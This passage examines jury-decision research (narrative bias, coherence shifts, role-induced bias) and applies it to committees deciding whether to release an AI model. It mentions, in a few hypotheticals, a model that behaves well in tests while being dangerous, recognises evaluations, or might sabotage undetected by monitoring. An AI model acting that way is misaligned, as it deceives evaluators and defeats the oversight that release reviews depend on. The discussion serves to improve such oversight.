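Asking people to explain a decision may prompt them to produce a story they did not use to make it. The next experiment, published in 1988, avoided this problem. As OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes it, participants read 119 statements from the Johnson trial, gave a verdict, and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also "remembered" more statements that were not on the list but followed from that story. Those who had voted not guilty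 showed the same pattern for the defence's story.

The false memories matter for any review in which people discuss evidence they read days earlier, because a reviewer whose account of the model depends on a certain finding may sincerely cite it even though it appears in no report. But the memory test cannot show that stories cause verdicts. Pennington and Hastie acknowledged that a juror could decide first and then build a coherent story to justify the decision.

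### The same evidence in a different order

To test whether stories cause verdicts, the researchers made one side's story easier to build than the other's. They recorded a 100-sentence summary of the Johnson trial, with 50 sentences for each side, and played it to 130 college students. Each side's sentences followed either the order of events (story order) or the order of testimony at the original trial (witness order). The prosecution always went first. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

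| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

Putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the conviction rate by about 22 percentage points, averaged over the two defence conditions. Doing the same for the defence lowered it by about 26 points. The odds of a guilty verdict were about eight times as high when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order as when only the defence's was. The order of sentences on a tape is equally probable whether Johnson is guilty or innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not have affected the verdict.

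When both sides used the same order, the conviction rates were close, at 59% and 63%. Story order helped whichever side used it when the other did not, rather than favouring conviction in itself. A similar imbalance arises in a deployment review when the case for release is a well-told memo and the case against it is a folder of unconnected test failures, or the reverse.

The students also rated each side's case as stronger when its evidence was in story order, and their rating of one side depended partly on how the other side's evidence was arranged. Whichever verdict they chose, they were most confident when both sides' evidence was in story order. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second coherent story lowers confidence. In that most confident group, 59% convicted and 41% acquitted, so at least 41% were wrong.

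Opening statements may work similarly. In an unpublished experiment that Hastie reports, mock jurors convicted 75% of the time after an opening statement that introduced the prosecution's story, and 40% of the time after one that introduced the defence's.

### Weak sources in a good story

For reviewers, Hastie and Pennington's most important conclusion is that jurors give more weight than an ideal evaluator would to a story's consistency and plausibility, and less to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the inferences drawn from the evidence.

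Inferences weaken quickly when they form a chain. Suppose a witness saw Johnson go into his house, which suggests that he fetched the knife, which suggests that he meant to use it, which suggests murder. If each of the three inferences has an 80% chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three are right is only 51%. In a story, the same steps read as one continuous action, and a juror has no obvious reason to ask how strong each inference is.

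Hastie and Pennington present this as an implication of their research and give no figure for the size of the error. An experiment they published in 1992 provides some support. They varied how easily jurors could construct a story, and this changed both the verdicts and the influence of evidence about credibility. Memory for the evidence was the same in every condition, so forgetting does not explain the result. The jurors gave doubts about a witness different weight depending on how the rest of the evidence was arranged, when the weight should have been the same.

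Connor Desai and Lagnado point out in *That's not the whole story* that the story model doesn't explain how people assess the credibility and reliability of evidence, or how that assessment affects the story. It is reasonable to expect reviewers to overlook weak sources in a good story, but the jury experiments don't show how much they should correct for this.

### One judgment at the end, or one after each item

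Asking people for a judgment after each item of evidence, instead of once at the end, might keep them from building a story. Pennington and Hastie compared the two approaches in two further experiments from 1992. Participants who gave a single judgment at the end behaved as the story model predicts, and neither Bayesian updating nor a running average described them well. When participants gave a judgment after each block of evidence, a simpler process called anchoring and adjustment fitted their answers. The completeness of the story had more effect in the conditions that encouraged people to build one.

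In anchoring and adjustment, people start from their current opinion and move it part of the way towards what each new item of evidence suggests. For example, a juror might start at a 50% probability of guilt and always move a quarter of the way. A prosecution item that suggests 90% raises the estimate to 60%, and a defence item that suggests 10% then lowers it to 47.5%. If the defence item comes first, the juror ends at 52.5%. The last item has the most influence, whereas under Bayes' theorem the order makes no difference.

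Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), found a much larger effect of this kind. They gave 159 people four prosecution items and four defence items from a case loosely based on Sally Clark's. Those who judged the case after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who read each side's evidence as a set before judging showed no reliable order effect. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side item by item and the second side as a set, and again showed no order effect.

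The researchers also asked participants how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. From these answers they calculated what each person's estimate of guilt should have been. People who judged item by item gave estimates close to the calculated ones, while those who judged whole sets were further off. When the defence came last, people who judged whole sets gave an average estimate of 50%, compared with a calculated 63%.

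These two results are compatible, even though order should not influence someone who follows Bayes' theorem. The calculation used each participant's own ratings of the evidence, so agreement with it shows only that people were consistent with their ratings, which could still be wrong. The most likely explanation is that people rated the strength of some items differently depending on what they had already read. A coherence shift, in which an emerging decision changes how people rate individual items, could produce this. Qiao and Lagnado note that the repeated questions about likelihood may also have made people more careful.

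Item-by-item judgment therefore reduces the influence of the story, but it can increase the influence of whatever comes last.

### Defining narrative bias

Narrative bias is having more confidence in a conclusion than the evidence justifies because the story behind it is complete and coherent. How much confidence is justified depends on the likelihood ratios of the pieces of evidence and on the dependence between them. A reviewer who is overconfident because a manager wants the model released has a different bias.

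In the invented deployment case, the evidence supported a 32% probability of serious harm. Suppose a neat story, that the model is dangerous but behaves well in tests, leads a reviewer to estimate 60% instead. The extra 28 points are narrative bias. A reviewer who finds the same story compelling but still estimates 32% is not biased. The bias can just as easily favour release, if the neat story is that the red-teamers provoked a harmless model.

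Causal explanation is a legitimate and often necessary part of weighing evidence, because people usually need some idea of what caused what before they can see how items of evidence depend on each other. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes 20 students who thought aloud about companies' liability for deaths and injuries. Twelve considered whether the company had caused the harm, and seven of these tested the idea by imagining the events without the company's action. For instance, they asked whether an assault in a shopping mall would have happened if the owner had hired more guards. This is a sound way to examine a causal claim, and the students did it without being told to. They also had to infer motives, and when they found a company liable, the most common motive they supplied was corporate greed. Without evidence of greed, that inference makes the story more complete but no better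 supported.

Stories may improve judgment. Burd and colleagues read the 1992 research as showing that mock jurors' verdicts matched the evidence better when it was presented as a story than when it was sorted by legal issue. *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (2013) is critical of the influence of stories on fact-finding but accepts that weighing them "may reveal as much as it distorts". Removing stories from a review could therefore remove useful information about how the evidence fits together.

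A vivid item, one that is concrete, emotional or easy to picture, can affect people strongly even if it isn't part of a story. At O.J. Simpson's murder trial, jurors saw horrifying photographs of the victims, and a prosecutor asked them to imagine saving a crying baby called Justice from a burning house, though the baby had no place in any story about the killings. The prosecution's timeline of Simpson's movements, by contrast, was a narrative, and a timeline can be persuasive even if every entry is dull. The order experiment separates the effects of vividness and story structure well, because the students heard the same sentences in all four conditions and only the arrangement changed. A shocking red-team transcript may have too much influence because it is vivid, because it completes a story, or both.

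### When the more complete story is also the better supported one

A useful definition must not count every complete story as a sign of bias. Suppose that, in an invented version of the Johnson trial, the evidence leaves murder and self-defence equally likely. A neighbour then testifies that Johnson went home after the argument and took the knife from a drawer. If the probability of this testimony is 60% given murder and 10% given self-defence, its likelihood ratio is 6, and the probability of murder rises to 86%.

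The testimony also fills the gap in the prosecution's story, which is now more complete and better supported than the defence's. A juror who moves to 86% is not biased, however much the story helped them get there. A juror who moves to 97% overshoots by 11 points, which is narrative bias only if the story's completeness caused the overshoot. A juror who refuses to move because they generally distrust neat stories makes the opposite error.

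Without the neighbour, a juror might simply assume that Johnson went home for the knife. The story would have the same parts as before. But if the even starting odds already accounted for how often people carry knives, the evidence would still support only 50%, and any increase because the story feels complete would be narrative bias.

Finally, suppose the neighbour does testify but has a grudge, and there is an even chance that the neighbour would have given this testimony whatever Johnson did. The probability of the testimony becomes 80% if it was murder and 55% if it was not, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5 and the probability of murder is 59%. The story is just as complete as it was with an honest neighbour, so a juror who judges by completeness will stay near 86%. In this way, narrative bias can lead people to give too little weight to a source's credibility.

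Under this definition, the answer can therefore differ between jurors who believe the same story, depending on where its parts came from. The definition is harder to apply to a real decision, because someone has to estimate what the evidence supports. Researchers can still detect an influence without that estimate by keeping the evidence constant and changing only how well it forms a story, as the order experiment did. Conviction rates of 31% and 78% cannot both be the right response to the same evidence, but the experiment does not show which was further from the right rate, or whether 60% would have been better.

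### Mock trials and missing answers

Nearly all of this research used mock jurors, who knew that nobody would go to prison, and many of them were students. Most of the cases were criminal, and the order experiment reduced a murder trial to 100 recorded sentences. Hastie and Pennington note that they had not studied cases that provoke strong emotion or prejudice, and that a few jurors did not carry out every part of the process.

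The evidence from civil cases is thinner but similar. Of the 20 students who thought aloud in the study by Hastie, 15 relied mainly on a narrative, three relied mainly on the legal requirements, and two fit neither group. Only one of the 20 fully considered every requirement in the judge's instructions. The case concerned a company's liability for a faulty boat, which is closer to a deployment decision than a stabbing is, but the students were still judging past events. A deployment review is largely about what a model will do, and reviewers may not turn a forecast into a story as readily.

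The lack of a known right answer is harder to overcome. *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment* observes that it affects real juries too. Burd and colleagues faced the same problem in their experiments on a defamation case, with 267 and 292 mock jurors. Jurors who gave one overall verdict were more likely to find for the plaintiff than those who answered separate factual questions on a form. The researchers couldn't tell whether the form had improved the verdicts, because nobody could check them against the truth.

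Research on jury performance as a whole is more encouraging than the story experiments might suggest. The review *Jury Decision Making* concludes that juries generally weigh evidence well and that their mistakes are the same kinds everyone else makes.

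## How an emerging decision changes the reading of the evidence

Experiments since the 1990s have found that as people move towards a decision, they rate the evidence for it as stronger and the evidence against it as weaker, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. It departs from Bayes' theorem, under which a reviewer first judges how strong each item of evidence is and then derives the conclusion from those judgments.

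The story experiments showed that verdicts depend on how well the evidence forms a narrative. Coherence shifts create a further problem by altering the ratings used to check a verdict. If committee members begin to lean towards release before they rate the evidence, their ratings will partly reflect that lean and seem to confirm it.

*Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* (Read, Snow and Simon, 2003) points out that Bayesian and similar models of judgment assume that people assess each piece of evidence independently, unless it really depends on another piece, and that they keep this assessment separate from reaching an overall conclusion. A coherence shift violates both assumptions.

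### How a network settles on a conclusion

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, describe a decision as a network. Each item of evidence and each possible conclusion is a node, and a node's strength is how firmly the person accepts it. Positive links join nodes that support each other, and negative links join nodes that conflict. The links work in both directions, so an item of evidence strengthens the conclusion it supports, and the conclusion also strengthens the item. The strengths keep adjusting until the network is stable. This process is called constraint satisfaction because each link limits which combinations of strengths fit together.

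In a hypothetical review, reviewers can conclude that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Each conclusion and each piece of evidence has a strength from −1 (firm rejection) to 1 (firm acceptance), and both conclusions start at 0. A clean evaluation (starting at 0.6) and an uneventful trial inside the company (0.3) support "safe". An alarming red-team transcript (0.4) and a staff complaint (0.3) support "dangerous". Each piece of evidence has a link of 0.25 to the conclusion it supports and −0.25 to the other, and the two conclusions are linked at −0.5.

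In each round, a node's new strength is its old strength plus the sum of its neighbours' strengths, each multiplied by the value of the link between them. Strengths are limited to between −1 and 1. In the first round, "safe" gains 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.3) and loses 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.3), so it rises to 0.05 and "dangerous" falls to −0.05. The items' strengths don't change in this round because both conclusions started at 0.

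In the second round, the conclusions start to affect the items. The uneventful trial rises from 0.3 to 0.325, gaining 0.0125 from the strength of "safe" and another 0.0125 from the weakness of "dangerous". The complaint falls by 0.025.

| | Start | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | 0 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Model is dangerous | 0 | −0.13 | −0.26 | −0.53 | −1 | −1 |
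| Clean evaluation | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Uneventful trial | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Alarming transcript | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | −0.08 | −1 |
| Staff complaint | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.18 | −1 |

The trial and the complaint started out equally strong and ended at opposite extremes, although nobody had learned anything new about either. The clean evaluation started slightly stronger than the transcript, and that small difference was enough to separate them. If the clean evaluation had started at 0.3 instead of 0.6, the network would have settled the other way.

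These models calculate coherence by multiplying the strengths of the two nodes on each link by the link's value, then adding up the results. In this network the total rises from 0 at the start to 2.5 at the end, which is the maximum. But the opposite outcome, with the sign of every node's strength reversed, also scores 2.5. A reviewer therefore cannot tell which conclusion is right from the sense that everything fits together.

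People rarely end up at such extremes. Simon and Read note that the process shifts weak or ambivalent beliefs more easily than firmly held ones. They also stress that it is usually helpful, as when readers use context to make out a smudged word. People mostly don't notice it happening.

### The Quest libel case

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) looked for coherence shifts in 54 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students judged an invented libel case. Jack Smith, an investor, had posted a negative message on an internet bulletin board about a software company called Quest. Quest's share price plummeted and the company went bankrupt. Quest, which had secretly been developing a product that might have saved it, sued Smith.

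The two sides disagreed on six points:

- whether the message was well founded
- whether it caused the collapse
- whether Smith acted out of spite
- whether he broke a company rule
- whether the law should regulate speech on the internet
- whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not.

Before they heard of the case, the students rated similar arguments in short, unrelated scenarios, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. The main analysis leaves out six students who changed their minds during the study. The other 48 split 26 to 22 in Quest's favour, so the case was almost evenly balanced, as the researchers had hoped. Yet 75% of them chose one of the two highest confidence levels out of five, and only 5% chose one of the two lowest.

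Average support for Quest's position across the six points rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among the students who found for Quest and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who found for Smith. The gap between the groups grew from about 0.6 to about 3.

Small shifts can produce a lot of confidence when they all go the same way. Suppose none of the six points favours either side, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the student, leaning towards Quest, treats each ratio as 1.5. Multiplying the six ratios turns even odds into 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. The student has in effect counted the lean six times. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) describes the general result as inflated support for the chosen decision.

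Before the case, only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were reliably positive, but afterwards 20 were. For example, students who thought Smith had acted out of spite were now more likely to think that the internet resembles a newspaper. Small random changes in opinion could explain the widening gap without any influence from the verdict on the ratings, since students whose ratings happened to drift towards Quest would naturally find for Quest. But random drift on one point should not predict drift on another, so it should not produce these correlations.

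In a later experiment, Holyoak and Simon also varied a single fact about Smith. Half of 64 students read that he had a history of honest concern for the companies he invested in, and half read that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. Smith's past is relevant to his motive, but it also changed how students rated the truth of his message and its role in the collapse. The groups did not differ reliably on free speech or the newspaper comparison, which have the least to do with his character.

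Holyoak and Simon tested a statistical model in which Smith's past directly affected only the students' judgment of his motive, and the effect then spread to the other points through the verdict. This model fitted the data better than three others based on the explanation that students who read about the unscrupulous Smith distrusted everything his side argued.

They also simulated the case with a network. The opinions represented in it started out weak and nearly balanced, apart from a slightly stronger one against internet regulation, and ended up firmly favoring Smith on every point. The simulation shows that constraint satisfaction could produce the shifts, but not that students' minds work this way, because the researchers chose the links themselves and did not try to match the students' ratings.

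### Before the verdict and after it

The theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs, suggests that people might shift their ratings only after deciding, to justify the choice they have made. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the original 54 students to wait for another judge's ruling before giving a verdict. While they waited, the students stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments. The researchers then told them the ruling would not come and asked for a verdict.

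The ratings had already shifted by the time the students stated a preliminary leaning, and they did not move reliably after the verdict. Six of the 30 students later reversed their leaning, so at least some had not yet committed to a decision. Still, stating a leaning may have pushed others towards one. Simon and Read cite stronger evidence that the shifts don't require a decision. The shifts also appear in people who are only trying to memorise a case, although they grow once people commit to a verdict.

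The students also misremembered their first ratings. Holyoak and Simon asked students in the experiment on Smith's character to reproduce those ratings about half an hour after giving them. Students who had found for Quest remembered an average of 0.16, when the true figure was −0.10. Those who had found for Smith remembered −0.81 instead of −0.34. In a smaller experiment, 18 students tried to recall their ratings two weeks later, a week after giving a verdict. Smith's supporters again remembered favoring him more strongly than they had, but Quest's supporters were accurate, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

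The shifts may not last. In later experiments on choices between job offers, Simon and several colleagues found that people's ratings drifted back towards their starting values after the decision. So a reviewer who rereads the evidence a month after a release might rate it much as they did at the start, and never learn that they had seen it differently on the day they approved the model.

### Other cases and larger samples

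Simon, Snow and Read published five more experiments in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (2004), using a case about an employee accused of theft. The pattern of shifts stayed the same when they changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and it appeared in people with different attitudes. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their ratings changed to match. In the fifth experiment the researchers assigned participants a verdict, which also strongly affected how they rated the evidence, even though an assigned verdict contains no information about the theft.

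Some of the beliefs that shifted had little to do with the crime. Soon after the theft, the employee had paid off a credit card debt. He said his sister had given him the money to repay a loan for her flower shop, and that he could not prove it because florists deal in cash. Simon and Read report that adding DNA evidence against him changed participants' beliefs about whether florists usually do.

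Shifts also occur when people make forecasts, which are closer to what a deployment review requires. Read and colleagues gave 183 people a description of a young couple and asked them to decide whether to spend $50 on an engagement present. Buying it implied a prediction that the couple would stay together. The participants' reading of the couple's history shifted to fit their choice. The researchers told some participants that the task would reveal their social intelligence, hoping to make them think harder, but their shifts were neither smaller nor larger than the others'. The same team also found shifts in a study of a murder case with 334 participants. In that study, unlike the one about the couple, the shifts extended to general beliefs, such as how accurate identifications usually are.

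Psychologists Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo measured predecisional distortion item by item, as people read. The term means interpreting new information in favour of whichever side is currently ahead. *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* treats this and coherence shifts as the same phenomenon. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) reports that 248 students first watched an official video for jurors that warned against hasty conclusions. They then read the documents in a mock civil or criminal case, marking which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win.

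Seventy-five percent of the students showed some distortion in favour of the leading side, as did 85% of the 148 prospective jurors with whom the researchers repeated the experiment at a Wisconsin courthouse. If people's ratings contain random errors, perhaps half of an unbiased group would seem to favour the leading side by chance, so these percentages overstate how common the bias is. The size of the distortion is more informative. It was about twice as large in the prospective jurors as in the students, and it grew with confidence in the leading verdict. Carlson and Russo suggest that the prospective jurors, who were older, may have started with stronger beliefs, according to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*.

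In the Quest case, each side always made the same arguments, so a student who cared most about one type of argument might have favored the side with the stronger argument of that type. *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) removed this problem in a study of 306 student jurors who considered a murder case. Every student saw six items of evidence, three pointing to guilt and three to innocence. The order of the items and the side each one supported varied at random. For example, a fingerprint report might incriminate the defendant for one student and clear him for another.

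Carbone's scale ran from −7 (strongly implying innocence) to 7 (strongly implying guilt). The averages below leave out 46 students who changed their verdict partway through.

| | Before the trial | Midway | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who convicted | 0.47 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Students who acquitted | −0.76 | −1.51 | −1.46 |

More than a third of the final gap between the groups existed before the trial began, so part of the disagreement came from how the students already viewed such evidence. The shift accounts for the rest, and it also affected what the students remembered. On average, those who convicted recalled their first rating as 1.66, more than a point above the true average.

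Midway through, the students said which way they were leaning, and then all of them saw the same two ambiguous items, phone records and a questionable alibi. Those leaning towards guilt rated the items as incriminating (2.20), and those leaning towards innocence rated them as helping the defendant (−0.84). The groups had already differed on similar items before the trial (1.00 and −0.55), and only the rise among the students who convicted was statistically reliable.

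Carbone found no shift in nine public defenders who judged the same kind of case. But they already read the evidence in the defendant's favour before judging the case, and such a small sample could easily miss a moderate effect, so the result is only weak evidence that professionals don't shift.

### One-sided search and motivated reasoning

A reviewer who suspects a model of deception may order only tests that could reveal deception. This is confirmation bias in the search for evidence, and it can leave a committee with a one-sided file. Coherence shifts can occur without one, as in the Quest case, where students on both sides had read the same arguments. Supplying the missing tests would correct a biased search, but a reviewer whose ratings have already shifted may read the new results the same way as the old ones.

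In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence according to what they want to be true. The students in the Quest case had no stake in the outcome, yet their ratings shifted. Wanting a particular conclusion can also start a shift, as in another experiment that Simon and Read describe, where participants judged a student accused of cheating in an exam. Those who were told that a drunk driver had killed her brother months earlier read the evidence as more favourable to her. In the network, sympathy is one more node, linked to the conclusion that she is innocent. Even if a company removed every financial incentive from its reviewers, their ratings could still shift because they are trying to make sense of conflicting evidence.

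### A theory that may explain too much

Simon and Read argue that the same process underlies many well-known biases. These include hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a person raises ratings of unrelated traits. One of their examples is a 1977 study in which Michael Mahoney sent a psychology paper to expert reviewers whose views on its topic he already knew. Reviewers who agreed with the results mostly recommended accepting it with moderate revisions, while most of those who disagreed recommended rejection or major revisions. Those who agreed also rated the method as sounder.

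The framework's breadth is also a weakness. Researchers decide which nodes to include and how strong the links are, so they can easily build a network that reproduces a known bias. In the simulations of the cheating case, the network's final strengths correlated at 0.68 with participants' average ratings, which is a respectable fit but doesn't rule out simpler explanations.

*Law and order effects*, an experiment with 407 law students, found that the evidence presented last had the most influence on ratings of guilt. Carbone found the same among students who received no special instructions, of whom 27% convicted when the defence went second and 52% when it went first. If an early lean distorted how people read later evidence, the side that went first should have had the advantage.

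Engel, Glöckner and Timme, in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, point out that coherence could lead an early interpretation to affect how people read later evidence, or let the last item settle a case that is still undecided. Both effects are plausible, but because the theory allows either, observing one gives it little support. The best evidence for coherence shifts is still the change in ratings of items that have no logical connection to one another.

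Simon and Read also make a prediction about narrative bias. They expect a biased conclusion to be more likely to prevail when it comes as a story or an analogy, because these create more and stronger links between the items of evidence. They present this as a question for future research. If they are right, a well-told account of a model would both persuade reviewers directly and change how they rate each test result.

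### When changing a rating is reasonable

Some changes that look like coherence shifts are good reasoning. Suppose a witness would pick out the suspect 80% of the time if the suspect were the thief, and 20% of the time if he were not. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that the witness picked the right man. A DNA result with a likelihood ratio of 25 raises the odds of guilt to 100 to 1. The chance that the witness was right is now 99%, so a juror is right to trust the identification more than before.

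But the witness is still four times as likely to pick out a guilty man as an innocent one, so the identification is no stronger as evidence than it was before. A juror who now puts this likelihood ratio at ten has counted part of the DNA evidence twice.

Many of the experiments blur this distinction. Read and colleagues, for instance, asked people whether an identification made it likely that the defendant was the person a witness saw. Someone convinced of his guilt for other good reasons might sensibly agree more strongly, so some of the measured shift in questions of fact may be legitimate. This reasoning doesn't justify the shifts towards an assigned verdict, and it is hard to apply to the comparison between the internet and a newspaper.

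Other evidence can also justify changing a likelihood ratio if it reveals something about how the source works. In the invented deployment case, the sign that the model recognised tests justified moving the clean evaluation's ratio from 0.53 to 0.95.

One can tell such a revision from a coherence shift by replacing the item that prompted it with another that supports the same conclusion equally strongly but has no bearing on the source. A reasonable revision should then disappear. Suppose the reviewer receives a customer's complaint instead of the sign of test recognition, and both have a ratio of 1.5. The complaint gives no information about how the model behaves in tests, so the ratio for the clean evaluation should stay at 0.53 and the probability of serious harm at 21%. A reviewer who still discounts the evaluation, moving its ratio to 0.95, will arrive at 32%. With the decision line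 at 25%, that reviewer will hold a model that the evidence supports releasing.

A single reviewer cannot easily run this test, because they cannot forget an item they have already seen, but researchers can give each version to a different group. A reviewer can at least write down the reason for a revision and check whether it concerns the source. For example, "the model may have known it was a test" is a reason to trust an evaluation less, but "the rest of the file looks bad" is not.

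Reversing the order of the evidence provides another check. A reasonable revision should end at the same rating whichever item comes first, so if the two orders give different ratings, something has gone wrong. But a strong enough lean could distort the ratings equally in both orders, and this check would miss it.

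## Assigned sides and group deliberation

Role-induced bias is a leaning in judgement that comes from having a side to argue, and it can start a coherence shift. The people who judge a model have often built it, attacked it or written the case for releasing it, so they may already have this bias before a release committee meets.

### Three experiments with a theft case

*Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) tested whether the bias persists once people have stopped arguing and have a reason to be accurate. Engel and Glöckner gave 149 students in Bonn a German version of the theft case that Simon, Snow and Read had used. Each student played an intern for the prosecution or the defence and had 20 minutes to sketch a pleading, with all the evidence available on a computer. The students then predicted how a real court had decided the case and earned €5 if they were right.

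In the second experiment, 92 students could earn €100, although the researchers paid it only one time in ten. They took almost twice as long over their predictions, but the gap between the two sides didn't shrink. In the third experiment, 29 students learned that they might settle the case through a plea bargain and that an accurate prediction would now help their own side.

| | Predicted a conviction (prosecution / defence) | Average estimated probability of guilt (prosecution / defence) |
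|---|---|---|
| €5 reward | 64% / 50% | 66% / 50% |
| €100 reward | 56% / 40% | 65% / 55% |
| Plea bargain | 46% / 37% | 65% / 49% |

The gaps of 14 and 16 points in the first experiment are evidence of bias because the students were randomly assigned their sides and all had the same file. Accuracy would have been a poor test of bias. Three of the four real judges would have convicted, so the students who had argued for the prosecution were right more often, but only because of the random assignment.

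The statistical support is weaker than the consistent pattern of results suggests. In the first experiment, the gap in predicted convictions was significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it looks for a difference only in the expected direction. In the second, the gap just missed significance even on that test, and reached it only after the researchers excluded seven people whose own verdict differed from the one they predicted. The third experiment was very small.

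In the plea bargain, prosecutors named the lowest fine they would accept and defenders the highest they would pay, where a conviction in court meant a fine of 100. If the defender's figure was at least as high as the prosecutor's, the fine would be the midpoint. Prosecutors asked for 70 on average and defenders offered 18. That gap probably overstates the difference in what the students believed. A defender who puts the chance of conviction at 49% should expect a fine of about 49 in court, so an offer of 18 looks more like a bargaining tactic. Engel and Glöckner say that neither side could gain by exaggerating, but under a midpoint rule a negotiator who exaggerates gets a better settlement whenever the two sides still reach a deal.

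### Playing down the other side's evidence

The students had rated similar evidence in everyday scenarios beforehand, on a scale from −500 to 500, and they rated the case evidence after predicting the verdict. Between the two ratings in the first experiment, students who had argued for the prosecution lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points and raised their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 10. Those who had argued for the defence lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 55 points and of the evidence for innocence by 16. After the researchers controlled for these changes, a student's side no longer had a reliable effect on the predicted verdict. Both groups had looked up each kind of evidence about equally often, so one-sided reading does not explain the bias.

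Engel and Glöckner conclude that the bias works mainly by playing down conflicting evidence. The second experiment showed the same pattern, but neither experiment had a neutral group. If moving from everyday scenarios to a criminal case lowered everyone's ratings, the assigned sides did not cause some of the apparent playing down. Participants also gave the ratings after making their predictions, so the predictions may have partly influenced the ratings.

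If the conclusion is right, reviewers who checked a release memo for exaggerated good news would miss most of the bias. In the hypothetical deployment case, the probability of serious harm was 32%, above the 25% decision line. Suppose the memo's author reports every reassuring result accurately but gives the alarming transcript a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3. The probability then falls to 24%, so the committee releases the model.

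Students who took longer than average to make their prediction showed no reliable bias in either of the first two experiments. The researchers measured this time but did not control it, so telling reviewers to slow down might not reduce bias. People who aren't biased may take longer because they find a close case harder to decide.

### Law students and a reminder to be neutral

A larger study gives firmer evidence that the bias exists. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued an insider trading case in groups of three. One student represented the government, one represented the defendant and one played a Supreme Court justice. Most had known their role for 40 minutes or less when they predicted the winner. Half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win,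 compared with 20% of the defendant's advocates and 40% of the justices.

In the last two semesters, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". In the classes that received their roles on the day, the gap between the advocates was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Spamann cites two experiments in which the bias disappeared. In one, by Babcock and colleagues, people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. In the other, people calculated the answer from separate probability estimates. Neither experiment tested lawyers or legal questions.

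Spamann points out that a 30-point gap could also arise if 70% of the students had no bias. So a committee shouldn't assume that everyone who has argued for a model misjudges it.

### Builders, attackers and authors of the case

Someone who writes the case for release and then votes on it is in nearly the same position as the students in Bonn. The staff who wrote Anthropic's Capability Reports also argued a case, though they did not make the final decision. The experiments suggest that people in either role would tend to underrate contrary findings, even if they had no bonus or promotion at stake and sincerely tried to be accurate.

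Red-teamers may see themselves as investigators rather than advocates, but investigators can also be biased. Engel and Glöckner describe an unpublished experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a suspected case of cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. Although participants were told to be fair and objective, their judgements leaned towards the side they worked for, and they wanted that side to win.

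But a disagreement between a model's builder and its attacker is weaker evidence of bias than a gap between two groups of students, because the builder and the attacker know different things. An engineer who dismisses an alarming transcript may be playing it down, or may know that the grading software was broken that day. People also choose their work, and those already worried about a model may be more likely to volunteer to attack it, so their views may have formed before they took the role. Spamann notes the same difficulty with evidence that practising lawyers overestimate their own side's chances.

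### Opposed sides or neutral judges

Molnar (2024), in *The Epistemic Potential of Adversarial Cooperation*, argues that groups reason best when their members have complementary biases. Members who favour a hypothesis develop it, and members who oppose it try to refute it. A detached group may do less of both, so a company could weaken its reviews by keeping advocates out.

The 18 mock juries that Ellsworth recorded discussing the Johnson stabbing provide some support for this. Jurors tended to bring up testimony that favoured the verdict they already preferred, so divided juries discussed more of the case. Some juries did not discuss a major issue when at most one juror favoured the verdict it bore on. Similarly, if nobody on a release committee wants to hold back the model, perhaps nobody will ask whether the company's monitoring would detect sabotage.

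Engel and Glöckner's experiments could not have detected this benefit because every student had the complete file, with no evidence left to find. Much of the evidence about an AI model doesn't exist until somebody thinks of a test and runs it, so opposed sides are more useful in a deployment review than they were in those experiments.

Assigning people to opposing sides helps to find evidence but is likely to distort how people rate it. The two sides' errors won't necessarily cancel out, since one side may have more staff or a better writer. The order experiment on the Johnson trial found that a side gains a lot when only its evidence is presented as a story. Engel and Glöckner also suggest that adversarial procedure may worsen the bias of judges and juries.

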